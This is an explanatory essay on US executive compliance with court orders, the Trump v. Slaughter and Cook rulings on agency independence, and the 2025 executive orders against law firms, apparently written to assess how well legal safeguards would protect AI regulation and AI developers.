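Judges can also apply pressure without relying on marshals. An essay in Just Security, a law and policy journal at New York University, argues that they can disqualify government lawyers who treat court orders as optional. Another Just Security essay describes how Minnesota's chief federal judge, Patrick Schiltz, called senior officials to testify and published a list of the orders the government had violated.

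Private parties who lose in court have a much harder time resisting the judgment than the executive does. If a company refuses to pay damages, the winner can collect from its bank account or force the sale of its property. The bank has little reason to protect its customer, because it may have to pay the money itself if it ignores the court's order. Nobody can collect from the US Treasury this way, and money damages are rarely available in suits over the legality of federal policy. An AI law that makes developers compensate the people they harm therefore depends less on a law-abiding president than a law that lets developers challenge the government's orders.

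### Whom a ruling protects

Until 2025 a single trial judge could issue a universal injunction, which stopped the government from applying a policy to anyone in the country. The Supreme Court largely ended the practice in Trump v. CASA in June 2025. The main argument for ending it, which City Journal made before the decision, is that the Constitution gives courts power over disputes between particular parties, so a remedy should cover only the party that sued. Universal injunctions had also frustrated presidents of both parties, since challengers could look for a sympathetic judge anywhere and needed to win only once. People can still sue together as a class, and the Court left open whether judges may annul a regulation for everyone.

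In 2025 the administration began holding many immigrants without a chance of release on bond. Mother Jones (2026), citing a Reuters review, reported that as many as 400 judges in some 4,400 cases had rejected the administration's reading of the law. These were habeas corpus cases, in which a detainee asks a judge to decide whether the detention is lawful. Most of the rulings covered only the person who had filed, so the government could obey nearly all of them and still keep the policy.

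CASA changes little for a frontier developer that the government has singled out, because that developer would be the one suing. It matters more when the government imposes an unlawful requirement on the whole industry, because even after a court blocked the requirement for the companies that sued, the government could keep applying it to every company that had not.

### Why executives usually obey

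Presidents have complied with court orders surprisingly often, given such weak sanctions. Harry Truman privately denounced the Supreme Court's 1952 ruling against his seizure of the country's steel mills, but he gave the mills back. Richard Nixon handed over the White House tapes in 1974 after losing in the same court, and had to resign soon afterwards.

The political scientist Georg Vanberg, who studied Germany's constitutional court, argued that governments obey when they expect voters to punish defiance. This requires voters to value the court and be able to see whether the government has complied, and enough of them must react together. The 2025 executive orders against law firms illustrate this coordination problem. If Vanberg is right, evasion should be most common where policy is complicated and hard to observe. AI safety fits that description fairly well. Few voters could tell whether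 an agency had really reopened a developer's licence application, and if the reasons were classified, most experts could not either.

The political damage from defying a court also depends on which court it is. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the damage is greater for an appeals court than for a trial court, and greatest for the Supreme Court. Consistent with this, the administration has shown the Supreme Court more respect than trial judges. During the argument in CASA, its top advocate told five different justices that the government would respect the Supreme Court's judgments and opinions. Baude and colleagues call this perhaps the broadest formal concession of its kind in history. But Trump has described trial judges' injunctions as "judicial tyranny" and the judges as radicals, and voters who believe this will not punish him for resisting them.

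A second explanation is that politicians protect independent courts because they expect to lose office one day and will then need protection themselves. The legal scholar Tom Ginsburg developed this insurance theory in work on new democracies. The incentive is strongest when elections are competitive. On this theory, a president who cannot run again has less reason for restraint, although his party and his officials may still need the courts' protection later. A party can also insure itself by filling the courts with its own people, as Fidesz did in Hungary.

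Governments also benefit from courts while in office. Bradley and Siegel (2026), in *The Supreme Court Under Threat*, note that courts lend legitimacy to some of the executive's contested actions. This administration has benefited greatly, because it won a long run of emergency requests to the Supreme Court in 2025. Those wins give it good reason to keep the Court's authority intact.

A president can't defy a court alone. Someone has to sign a letter, put a detainee on a plane or tell a judge something untrue, and some officials refuse. In 2025 the Justice Department put one of its lawyers on leave after he was candid with a judge. That June, a whistleblower told Congress that department officials had ignored immigration rulings and misrepresented facts. The check these officials provide weakens as they resign or lose their jobs, and it would weaken further if AI systems took over their work.

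### How often officials have disobeyed

Journalists and researchers have produced several counts of violations, from a few dozen to well over a thousand, because they counted different things.

The *Washington Post* reviewed 337 lawsuits filed against the administration and found that judges had ruled against the government in 165 of them by mid-July 2025. In 57 of those 165, or about 35 percent, someone accused the government of defying or frustrating the court, according to Scottish Legal News' *Trump administration accused of flouting court rulings in over 50 cases*. The accusations ranged from ignoring rulings outright to withholding evidence. Judges often agreed with the accusations, but the *Post* counted cases on a plaintiff's allegation alone.

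Thanawala (2026), writing for the Associated Press in *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power*, used a stricter test, counting only lawsuits in which a trial judge had ruled that the administration was violating an order. There were at least 31 in the administration's first fifteen months, about one in eight of the lawsuits in which courts had at least temporarily blocked its actions. That is fewer than the *Post* counted, although the period is more than twice as long. The count excludes four other cases in which judges criticised the government's response without clearly finding a violation.

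Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)* (2026) counted 34 cases by March 2026, a similar total, but used a looser test. It includes cases where a judge expressed concern about compliance, such as one where the government's conduct "hardly appeared to comply" with an order. It also covers orders that had little to do with policy, such as a ban on prejudicial public comments about a murder defendant.

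All three counts mainly cover lawsuits over policies and other large disputes. The Associated Press and Just Security separately count individual detention cases, where the numbers are much larger. Just Security counted at least 740 in June 2026. Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, published its first list in April, *Three Hundred Habeas Cases in Which the Government Has Defied Court Orders* (Pompilio and Wittes, 2026). *The Situation* (Pompilio and Wittes, 2026) added 56 cases four days later, and the total had reached 1,444 by December (Pompilio, 2026, *1,444 Cases*).

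Part of that growth comes from better searching. Federal courts do not label violations of orders in their records, and judges describe them in different words, so the Lawfare team used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to write programs that searched court records for likely cases. A person then checked each one. Lawfare's *Tracking Government Non-Compliance in Habeas Corpus Cases* says the list counts cases rather than violations and leaves out cases in which officials annoyed a judge without violating a specific order.

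The violations vary widely in seriousness. Of the first 300 cases, 143 involved a late or missing court filing, the most common problem. In 110 the government released someone late, by anywhere from a few hours to weeks. In 49 it moved detainees to another district despite a court order, and in eight it deported people despite one. Pompilio and Wittes found that judges almost always got the government to comply in the end, usually by threatening contempt. The people responsible almost never faced consequences, and in most cases the court never identified them.

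These counts are hard to turn into a rate. ProPublica's *Tracking the Historic Rise of Habeas Cases Filed by Detained Immigrants* (Talbot, Rebala and Astudillo, 2026) counted 100,793 such cases between January 2025 and the start of December 2026. Lawfare's 1,444 would be about 1.4 percent of them. The true rate is probably higher, because nobody has checked most of the records and many of the petitions never led to an order that the government could break. In New Jersey, a judge made the Justice Department check its own files, and the department found 52 violations across 547 cases, or nearly one for every ten, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Another judge later called the list incomplete. Many of these violations did not appear in the public case records, so outside researchers would have missed them.

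The violations also vary widely by place. Minnesota accounted for 199 of Lawfare's first 300 cases. A large immigration operation there produced a flood of petitions that the local federal prosecutors' office lacked the staff to handle. In Chicago, which had seen a major operation earlier, the government generally released people when judges ordered it to. Much of the disobedience therefore probably came from overload rather than a decision to defy the courts. But overload still harms the people who are held too long, and the government chose to run an operation that its lawyers could not keep up with.

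Comparisons with earlier presidents rest mostly on memory. Legal scholars and former judges told Thanawala they could recall at most a few violations in the full term of any other recent administration, including Trump's first. Nobody had searched those administrations' records as carefully, and the current administration has faced more than 700 lawsuits. Even so, more careful searching is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

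The counts also miss cases in which a judge asks for less because a stronger order might provoke defiance, so a good record of compliance can partly reflect judges' fear of testing the executive. Historians think the Supreme Court held back in this way in several cases under Franklin Roosevelt. In the case of Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whom the government had wrongly deported to El Salvador, the Court told officials to "facilitate" his release, a loose word that left them considerable room.

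### The administration's reply

The administration denies that it defies courts. Its spokeswoman told Thanawala that higher courts had overturned "unlawful district court rulings" and that it would keep complying with lawful ones. Will Chamberlain of the Article III Project, a conservative legal group, said the administration was "generally complying, appealing and winning."

The record partly supports this. In 15 of the 31 lawsuits the Associated Press examined, a higher court allowed the underlying policy, limited the trial judge's efforts to correct or punish the violation, or did both. Sunshine Sykes, a federal judge in California, ruled against the no-bond detention policy in December 2025, but the government continued the policy after a senior Justice Department official said the ruling was not binding. In March 2026 an appeals court found that Sykes had probably exceeded her authority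 by requiring bond hearings nationwide. Trial judges have also been accused of defiance. In 2025 Justice Neil Gorsuch warned them against disregarding the Supreme Court's emergency orders, and an official made a similar charge in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Agenda Stuck in Legal Wrangling Despite Supreme Court Wins*.

Many trial judges may therefore have been wrong about the law, but in American law a party must normally obey an injunction, even a mistaken one, until a higher court lifts it. A promise to comply with "lawful" rulings does little to constrain the government if the government decides which rulings are lawful. In some of the 15 cases, moreover, the higher court only restrained the trial judge and did not find that the government had complied. Baude and colleagues also note that the administration chooses which defeats to take to the Supreme Court, so it can pick its strongest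 cases.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor has complained that the Supreme Court "rewards noncompliance" when it sides with the government in such cases. Officials who expect to win on appeal have less reason to obey a trial judge while they wait. Officials eventually backed down in about a third of the 31 lawsuits. Of the judges who found violations, 22 were Democratic appointees and seven were Republican appointees, so partisanship could explain some of the findings but not all.

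### From open refusal to relabelling

Officials rarely refuse outright to obey court orders. In one of the clearest examples on Just Security's list, an injunction in a social services case set a 30-day deadline for processing, and government lawyers confirmed in court that the government had no plans to correct its violation. In the Abrego Garcia case, senior officials said repeatedly that he was not coming back, but they brought him back in June 2025 to face criminal charges.

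Delay is more common. In early 2025 a judge ordered the government to resume foreign aid payments it had frozen. Two months after the first order, lawyers for aid groups said the government had taken "literally zero steps" to allocate the money. An agency can usually point to a real difficulty, such as staff shortages or the need to review each contract.

Officials can also read an order so narrowly that it forbids almost nothing. A judge in a case about refugee admissions accused the Justice Department of "hallucinating new text" in an appeals court's order. A dispute over school mental health grants is a less clear example. After a judge blocked the Education Department from ending the grants, the department at first limited new funding to six months. It said it wanted to see progress before paying more and the injunction did not forbid the limit. The states that had sued called the limit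 an end run, and some school districts sent layoff notices because they could not count on a full year of funding.

Relabelling means stopping the forbidden action and doing much the same thing under another name or legal power. One judge found that the federal disaster agency had carried out a "covert" rebranding of a funding freeze. In October 2025, after a judge had blocked the deployment of Oregon's National Guard to Portland, the administration turned to Guard troops from California and Texas. The judge called this a direct contravention of the order, but held nobody in contempt. Protect Democracy's *The Trump administration’s conflict with the courts, explained* calls such tactics "legalistic noncompliance", meaning the use of legal language and procedure to mask defiance. Protect Democracy litigates against the administration, and its label implies bad faith, but the administration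 may have imposed the second round of tariffs in good faith.

If an AI company won in court, the government would most likely respond by relabelling, because it has many ways to reach the same result under a different law. If a judge struck down a formal ban on a developer's models, agencies could let its contracts lapse, prefer a rival's bid, or hold up an export licence. Each decision would have its own legal basis and a plausible reason. The company would have to prove that the new decision continued the old one, which means proving motive, often without access to classified evidence. Anthropic, which sued in 2026 over its exclusion from Pentagon work, faces this risk even where it wins.

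The next most likely response would be to read the order narrowly, since an order about AI would be full of terms, such as "model" and "deployment", that lawyers can argue over for months. Delay would hurt a developer more than most litigants, because a model can be out of date before the case ends. Open refusal seems the least likely, because the public would easily see it and it invites a quick appeal to the Supreme Court, the one court the administration has promised to respect.

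The wording of the order makes some difference. A detailed injunction makes violations easier to prove, but officials can more easily get around it. A broad one, which forbids the government to punish the company by any means, covers more of the other methods officials might try, but makes it easier for them to claim they misunderstood it. Baude and colleagues set out the arguments for each without choosing between them. In either case, a company's right to sue only partly passes the defiance test, because its lawyers may have to return to court each time the government tries something else.

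Judges trust the government less than they used to because of its repeated evasion. Under the presumption of regularity, courts assume that officials have acted properly and for the reasons they state, unless there is clear evidence otherwise. By March 2026, Just Security had counted 90 cases, excluding detention cases, in which judges distrusted the government's information or statements. This distrust could considerably help a developer contesting a national security decision, since such decisions often survive because judges accept the government's account of facts that nobody else can check. But much of the open distrust has come from trial judges, and the government would probably appeal if it lost.

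## Trump v. Slaughter and the independent AI agency

A judge who no longer trusts what the government says about a dangerous AI model needs facts from someone the president cannot fire for reporting them. For most of the past century, American law provided such people through independent agencies, which were run by specialists whom the president could appoint but not easily remove. In June 2026, the Supreme Court struck down this protection at one such agency in Trump v. Slaughter, and its reasoning probably applies to most of the others.

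The agency was the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices. Its five commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms, so a new president inherits some whom a predecessor chose. No more than three may belong to the same party, so there is usually a commissioner with a reason to object in public. The law also gave them for-cause removal protection, which meant a president could dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Long terms and party balance depend on this protection, because a president who can dismiss anyone can end terms early and remove the other party's commissioners. With all three rules in force, a commissioner could publish a finding that embarrassed the president without being dismissed for it.

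AI proposals borrowed the idea, including a 2023 framework by Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, that called for an "independent oversight body" to license AI developers. Industry leaders repeatedly endorsed the idea before Congress that year, as Wilf-Townsend (2026) recounts in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*. A licensing office can cripple a developer by refusing its model, or enrich it by refusing a rival's, and the framework relied on the body's independence to keep politics out of those decisions. The framework was only an outline, but a statute implementing it would probably have copied the FTC's rules.

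### The firing and the ruling

Trump nominated Rebecca Slaughter, a Democrat, to the FTC in 2018, and the Senate confirmed her unanimously. In March 2025, after the former chair's resignation had left two members from each party, Trump fired both Democrats, Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He accused neither of neglect or misconduct. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and cited his authority under Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the president's powers.

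Slaughter sued, and a close precedent supported her case. Franklin Roosevelt had fired a conservative FTC commissioner, William Humphrey, over politics in 1933. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In Humphrey's Executor v. United States (1935), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the estate. It described the FTC's work as "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", and concluded that Congress could limit the president's power to remove its members. A federal trial judge followed that ruling and ordered Slaughter's reinstatement, and an appeals court declined to suspend the order. The Supreme Court then suspended the order and took over the case. On 29 June 2026, it overruled Humphrey's Executor by a 6-3 vote in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

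Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, began with Article II, which gives "the executive Power" to a single president and makes him responsible for the faithful execution of the laws. Roberts reasoned that the president can't execute them alone, that officials who do it for him use his power, and that he can answer for what they do only if he can dismiss them. Roberts wrote that the first Congress accepted this when it created the first departments in 1789, and that the Court confirmed it in a 1926 case about a postmaster. Humphrey's Executor had exempted the FTC from this rule by treating it as if it used no executive power. Yet the commission writes binding rules, decides cases against companies in its own hearings, and sues for penalties that can run to billions of dollars.

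Roberts also doubted that protected commissioners ever escape politics, since they tend to become more dependent on Congress. He argued that if Congress could shield any agency whenever that seemed reasonable, it could remove most of the Justice Department from the president's control.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, replied that the Constitution has no clause on removal. In her reading, the Congress of 1789 debated whether the president could remove officials without congressional permission, but never decided whether Congress could limit removal. Later Congresses and more than a dozen presidents had relied on the 1935 ruling to create dozens of agencies. She agreed that officials should answer to the president, but thought that continuity and impartiality mattered too, and that the elected branches should decide how to balance these goals. The president could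 already name the FTC's chair, shape its budget, and dismiss a commissioner who did the job badly.

Formally, the ruling covers only the FTC. But the Congressional Research Service, in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), points to the majority's broad test, under which an agency uses executive power whenever it carries out a law against private parties. A body that can refuse a developer a licence clearly meets that test. The closest existing model may be the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Sotomayor listed among the agencies likely to lose their removal protections. Congress could still create the oversight body that Blumenthal and Hawley wanted, with expert members from both parties, but the president could fire them all after an unwelcome decision.

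### Why the Court spared the Federal Reserve

On the same day, the Court decided another dismissal case the other way, by five votes to four. The case concerned Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Governors serve fourteen-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". No president had ever fired one, but in August 2025 Trump tried to fire Cook over an accusation that she had committed mortgage fraud before she took office.

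In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court let Cook stay in office while her lawsuit continued, because Trump had given her no proper account of the evidence and no real chance to answer it. Roberts, Justice Brett Kavanaugh and the three Slaughter dissenters formed the majority. The ruling allows Trump to try again with a fair procedure, and it leaves open whether the accusation is true or serious enough to count as cause.

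The government had not challenged the Fed's protection itself, but Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that it was unconstitutional, and the majority cited history in response. Private stockholders chose the directors of the First Bank of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791, and the president could appoint only a fifth of the directors of the Second Bank, chartered in 1816. The majority reasoned that the Fed follows this tradition and a founding-era principle that politicians should not interfere with monetary policy. Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook* calls this history superficial and concludes that the majority really made a policy judgement that presidential control of interest rates would do too much damage. Kavanaugh's concurrence gives this reading some support, since he warned that even temporary doubt about the Fed's status could cause turmoil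 in the world economy.

An AI agency could claim the same exception by arguing that political control of AI testing would be just as dangerous. If Brookings is right about the majority's motives, that argument has some chance. But the Congressional Research Service, in *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), suggests the Court might look for founding-era precedents, and the first Congresses created nothing like an AI regulator. The agency would also need at least two votes from the *Slaughter* majority.

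Congress might instead give the job to the Fed itself. The U.S. Supreme Court seems to have anticipated this, saying in a footnote that it was not suggesting Congress could give the Fed new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". Testing whether a model helps people build biological weapons has nothing to do with monetary policy. Brookings also asks whether the Fed could lose its own protection if it took on an unrelated power, which would be a serious loss for the sake of an experiment in AI regulation.

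An agency without enforcement powers is a more promising design. In Slaughter, the U.S. Supreme Court said that Congress may still set up independent agencies to assist with its own work, and cited an earlier case that distinguishes gathering information from suing people. An agency that tested models and published the results, but could not license, fine or sue anyone, might therefore keep for-cause protection. The Court also left open whether Congress can protect the judges of specialised courts such as the Tax Court. If it can, a similar tribunal might hear developers' appeals against licence refusals. Neither design is legally secure yet, and Sotomayor pointed out that the majority treats rulings by such tribunals as executive power too, without explaining why the tribunals might be exempt.

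### What Congress can still require

The Senate must still confirm an agency's leaders. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also bar a commission from acting without a minimum number of members, or require a supermajority for its decisions, so that someone from the minority party would have to agree. A supermajority rule needs careful drafting now that the president can dismiss the minority members. If the law requires two-thirds of the sitting members, he can fire the dissenters and leave a unanimous commission. If it requires four votes from five seats, firing two members leaves the commission unable to act until the Senate confirms replacements. That may suit a president who wants no regulation, unless the law bars developers from releasing new models without the commission's approval.

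Procedural duties also survive. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to prescribe general procedures for agencies, as the Administrative Procedure Act does. That law makes agencies explain new rules and lets courts set aside arbitrary decisions. An AI statute could also require an agency to publish each model's test results by a fixed date, along with the reasons for any decision that departs from them. The president could still dismiss the official responsible, but the public could see that the report was missing, and the statute could let a developer or a state sue to force its publication. Such a lawsuit passes the defiance test only to the extent that officials obey the judge, and much national security work falls outside these procedures.

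A body inside Congress is better protected from the president. Twelve members of Congress, half from each party, oversaw the former Office of Technology Assessment and appointed its director, so the president could not dismiss anyone there. The Slaughter ruling does not affect that arrangement, since an advisory office has no enforcement power. A revived office could check the executive's claims about a model, but it could not stop a release, and it would need new legal powers to make a developer hand over a model for testing.

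The president has nonetheless tried to dismiss an official in one of Congress's own institutions. In May 2025 the White House told Shira Perlmutter, who runs the Copyright Office at the Library of Congress, that she had lost her job. Her office had published a report the day before that questioned some uses of copyrighted work in AI training, though the timing does not prove a connection. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court let her stay in office while she sues, without deciding who is right. A revived Office of Technology Assessment should be safer because the president would not appoint anyone there, whereas he appoints the head of the Library.

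The federal government's own AI testing centre is much more exposed. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the Commerce Department, and its leaders answer to the Commerce Secretary. It measures what models can do, develops tests and publishes findings, but makes no binding decisions. CAISI never had for-cause protection, so the Slaughter ruling did not directly affect it.

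The larger risk is to its staff. The majority did not say whether its reasoning applies to lower-ranking officials and ordinary civil servants. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, noted in a separate opinion that a 2026 rule had already removed the usual protections against dismissal from tens of thousands of federal posts. If the people who run CAISI's tests lose those protections, they may soften a finding before anyone asks them to. The EU's top court feared this kind of "prior compliance" when Hungary replaced its data protection supervisor.

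### What the lost protection was worth

Defenders of the ruling say it restores electoral accountability. Smith (2026), in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a commentary for the conservative Daily Signal, stresses that the power to remove commissioners belongs to any president. A future president who wanted strict AI rules could replace reluctant commissioners on the first day. How much AI risk a country should accept is also a political question, and it is reasonable for voters to be able to remove whoever decides it.

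This argument works best for broad policy, which voters can see. It is much weaker for a single licence or test result, which few voters will hear about or be able to judge. The gain in accountability was probably modest because, as Sotomayor pointed out, the FTC's priorities already shifted from one president to the next.

Critics say that the ruling removes a protection against favouritism, and Gorsuch partly agrees. He warned that a business out of favour with the White House might survive an investigation by one agency, but perhaps not a series of actions by several agencies that now answer to the same person. He added that Congress can't easily take those powers back, because the president can veto the attempt. Wilf-Townsend expects the temptation to play favourites to grow if a few "national champion" companies come to dominate AI, since a president could then trade lenient regulation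 for their support.

Recent events bear out the worry, but they also show that an independent agency might have done little about it. The federal actions against Anthropic in 2026 came from the Defense and Commerce Departments, which have always answered to the president. An independent AI agency would have helped only if Congress had also moved those departments' powers to it. Removal protection also doesn't restrain an official who already agrees with the president. In September 2025 the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, an independent agency that licenses broadcasters, hinted that the agency would have more work to do if companies took no action over a late-night host's remarks.

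In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn't need one*, Andrew Freedman argues that agency independence was always partly an illusion, because commissioners faced real risks for defying a president and were rewarded for falling in line. He would separate the measurement of AI systems from decisions about them, and give the measurement to CAISI and accredited private testers. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes such testers, so he has an interest in dismissing independent agencies. But he is right about the pressures on commissioners. According to Gorsuch, Humphrey owed his seat mainly to party loyalty. Even before the ruling, a 2025 executive order had extended White House review to many independent agencies.

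A partial protection can still matter. The Trump administration thought it worth dismissing dozens of protected officials and defending the dismissals all the way to the Supreme Court. Cook kept her seat while she sued because her protection held, while Slaughter lost hers. The majority in Cook's case accepted that a governor who could be removed on any pretext would have that in mind when deciding what to say and how to vote. An official deciding whether to report that a model is dangerous would surely have it in mind too.

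Freedman's alternative has a similar weakness. A commenter on the essay asked what would make an administration honour a measurement it dislikes. Freedman's answer, in effect, is that if the findings are public, Congress and the states can act on them even when the president will not. That works only if the findings are published, and CAISI publishes its findings through a department whose head the president can replace.

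## The 2025 orders against law firms

The president can make a private company risky to hire, even though he cannot dismiss anyone who works there. In March and April 2025, Trump signed executive orders against five large law firms. Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued, and all four won. Paul Weiss, the fifth firm, made a deal with the White House, and eight other firms then made deals before any order named them. Because broadly similar firms chose differently, comparing them gives some evidence of the consequences of resisting and of conceding.

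### What the orders threatened

The orders told agencies to suspend the security clearances of the firms' lawyers, restrict their access to federal buildings and cancel the firms' government contracts, according to States United's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*. They also ordered a review of government contracts held by the firms' clients, the Miami Herald reported. Lawyers need clearances to work on classified cases, and they cannot easily meet their clients' regulators if they are shut out of federal buildings.

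The review of clients' contracts was probably the most dangerous part. A defence supplier that used Perkins Coie could protect its own government business by hiring a different firm, so the government could hurt Perkins Coie without doing anything more. The firm told the court that many of its biggest clients held or sought government contracts, and that several had withdrawn work within days.

Each order cited the firm's past work or lawyers. Perkins Coie had represented Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign and hired the researchers behind a discredited dossier on Trump and Russia. Jenner & Block had employed Andrew Weissmann, a prosecutor in Robert Mueller's investigation of Russian interference in that election (Axios, *Trump order hitting ex-Mueller prosecutor's firm is unconstitutional*, 2025). WilmerHale had employed Mueller himself, and Susman Godfrey had represented a voting-machine company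 that sued over false claims about the 2020 election. The administration also accused the firms of racial discrimination in their diversity programmes.

Some of these complaints had a basis. The Clinton campaign had agreed to pay a fine for reporting its payments for the dossier as legal fees, and Perkins Coie had opened its diversity fellowships to all students only after a lawsuit in 2023. But election regulators and discrimination law already covered such conduct and gave the accused a hearing, whereas the orders penalized the firms before they had one.

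### The rulings and the appeal

Perkins Coie sued on 11 March 2025, and a judge suspended most of the order the next day. Four judges, appointed by presidents of both parties, then issued permanent rulings for the four firms between early May and late June. In the last ruling, *Susman Godfrey LLP v. Executive Office of the President* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), the judge observed that every court to consider such an order had found grave constitutional violations and blocked the entire order.

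Government lawyers argued that the president may decide whom to trust with the nation's secrets. Their main difficulty was that the orders openly stated why the firms were targeted. In *Jenner & Block LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2025), the judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia wrote that the order "makes no bones about why it chose its target", namely the firm's causes, its clients and a lawyer it once employed. The First Amendment forbids the government to punish people for such things. An AI developer would have weaker evidence of motive if agencies quietly let its contracts lapse.

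The Justice Department appealed, moved to drop the appeal in early 2026, and soon changed its mind. The appeals court let it continue, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. Three judges heard the case on 14 May 2026 and had apparently not ruled by late November. The government argued that the First Amendment does not protect a law firm's commercial associations, including whom it hires, the Miami Herald reported. Paul Clement, a former Republican-appointed solicitor general, replied for the firms that the orders attacked lawyers' ability to represent their clients zealously.

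The government has a better argument on security clearances. Its lawyer said courts have no authority to review them, and the judges pressed both sides on the point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges*. Courts have long deferred to the executive on who may see secrets, so the judges could strike down the rest of the orders but leave clearances to the president. That would be a partial defeat for law firms and a more serious one for frontier developers, whose staff need clearances to work on classified military systems.

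The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group that filed a brief supporting the firms, argued that the orders make success in the legal market depend on political favour. It warned that a later administration could use the same power against firms that had represented energy or technology companies.

### What the settling firms promised

Trump issued an order against Paul Weiss on 14 March. Six days later the firm promised $40 million of free legal work for causes the administration supported, and Trump withdrew the order. Skadden, Willkie Farr, Milbank and Cadwalader later promised $100 million each. Kirkland & Ellis, Latham & Watkins, Simpson Thacher and A&O Shearman promised $125 million each, for causes such as helping veterans and fighting antisemitism, according to AP's *Trump reaches deals with 5 law firms* (2025). The nine pledges total $940 million.

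Paul Weiss settled eight days after a judge quickly blocked a similar order against Perkins Coie. Its chairman, Brad Karp, told staff that winning in court would not have solved the problem, because clients would still have seen the firm as out of favour with the administration. Even if a court stops an agency from cancelling a client's contract, it cannot make the client stay with the firm. The right to sue therefore only partly passes the punishment test, even when judges act quickly and officials obey them.

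The direct cost to the richest firms was small. Kirkland's pledge equals about 1.4 percent of its 2024 revenue, which was nearly $9 billion according to Public Notice's *The lawyers who caved*. By November 2026 Kirkland had done $11.8 million of free work for the government, including about $4 million for the Commerce Department and $2.2 million for the Defense Department, according to ABA Journal's *Kirkland provided $11.8M in free legal work for Trump administration* (2026). The firm valued its work for outside clients in the listed causes at another $18.7 million, according to Elias's *Big Law sold out to save itself*. Together, the two amounts are about a quarter of the pledge after nineteen months.

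The terms of the firms' agreements were less clear. Kirkland told Congress that the only written statement of its terms was Trump's social media post, according to Raw Story's *'Implicit or overt threats'* (2026), which summarises a *New York Times* investigation. The firm turned down requests to work on the census, the renaming of the Kennedy Center and a plan for mail ballots. It denies any quid pro quo and says it remained free to refuse work, while three Democratic lawmakers call the deal coerced, according to The Dispute Index's *Kirkland & Ellis free legal work for the Trump administration* (2026). Both accounts may be partly true. Kirkland could refuse particular requests, but with no written terms beyond the post, it could not know how many refusals the White House would tolerate.

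Firms that made deals still faced government pressure. The American Bar Association, which is separately suing over the orders, asked for messages from Boris Epshteyn, Trump's personal lawyer, who negotiated the deals. In July 2026 the Justice Department subpoenaed the same information from the nine firms that had settled and the four that had sued. *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals* (Masnick, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that some settling firms feared a new executive order if they resisted.

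### What became of both groups

The evidence on whether settling firms lost clients and staff is patchy, and much of it comes from writers who despise the deals. In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that at least eleven large companies were moving work away from settling firms, or planned to give more to firms that had fought the orders. Microsoft moved one case from Simpson Thacher to Jenner & Block. Several prominent litigators left Paul Weiss to start their own firm, and Above the Law's *New Lawsuit Seeks To Find Out What Exactly Is Up* (2025) describes lawyers leaving other settling firms. But a few departures and moved cases are minor losses for firms of this size. The legal journalist David Lat said in mid-2026 that things had not turned out that badly for the firms that settled. Masnick reports this opinion and disputes it.

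The firms that sued also survived. Perkins Coie, which had looked the most endangered, agreed in late 2025 to merge with the international firm Ashurst. It is hard to tell how much either group gained or lost by its choice, because the groups differed from the start. Susman Godfrey does little besides litigation. Kirkland and Paul Weiss earn much of their money from mergers and other deals, which often need federal approval, so they had more to lose from a long dispute with the government.

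The effect on which cases firms take is probably more important. Lat found that large firms, including those no order had named, were mostly missing from the many lawsuits against the administration's policies. Some firms that settled were exceptions. Milbank cut its rates to represent cities that limit cooperation with immigration enforcement, according to Above the Law's *There's No Absolution For Biglaw Firms Suing The Administration* (2025). A rich AI developer could still find good lawyers to challenge the government, but a whistleblower or a small auditing company, which would need a large firm to work for free, might not.

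### Weingast's coordination model

Karp also told staff that Paul Weiss had hoped other large firms would support it publicly, but that some had instead tried to take its clients and lawyers. The political scientist Barry Weingast analysed this kind of problem in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997). In his model, a ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups. If he abuses one group, he fails if both resist, but if only the victims resist, he wins and they are harmed by the fight as well as the abuse. Limits on the ruler hold only if each group expects the other to defend those limits.

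A ruler can prevent this by sharing the gains with the group he leaves alone. Weingast's main example is England in the 1680s, when the Crown attacked the Whigs and the Tories went along with it. After James II turned on the Tories too, the two parties united to remove him in 1688. The settlement that followed listed things a king could not do. Weingast thinks such lists matter because people who disagree about politics can still use them to recognise a violation and predict that others will resist it.

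Suppose two firms each face a demand from the government. A firm loses 3 if it concedes, 10 if it resists alone, and 1 if both resist. The table shows one firm's losses.

| | The other firm resists | The other firm concedes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This firm resists | 1 | 10 |
| This firm concedes | 3 | 3 |

If a firm puts the chance that the other will resist at *p*, its expected loss from resisting is 1 × *p* + 10 × (1 − *p*), or 10 − 9*p*. That is less than the loss of 3 from conceding only if *p* is above 7/9, about 78 percent. A firm that thinks its rival has a 70 percent chance of resisting should still concede, since its expected loss from resisting is 3.7.

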